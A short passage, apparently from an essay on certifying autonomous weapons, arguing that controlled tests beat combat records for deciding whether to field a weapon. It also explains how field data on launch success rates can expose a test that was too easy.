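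Tests have other advantages. Testers know whether the object was a tank or a tractor because they put it there. They can repeat an attack with only the software changed, and can create a situation that has not arisen in any war. They can also use empty vehicles to find a fault that would kill civilians in combat. A combat record exists only after somebody has decided to field the weapon, so it cannot justify the first decision to field it. A record from one war also may not apply in the next. West and Strasiser themselves argue that commanders in the Pacific and Europe may need different mixes of systems.

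Investigators can also use field data to check the tests. Suppose a certificate predicts 90% success by day in open desert, and investigators examine 100 randomly chosen launches under those conditions and find 70 successes. The shortfall is much too large to be bad luck. Either the conditions differed from those assumed in the certificate, or the test was too easy. If the test was too easy, every other munition that passed it needs to be re-examined.
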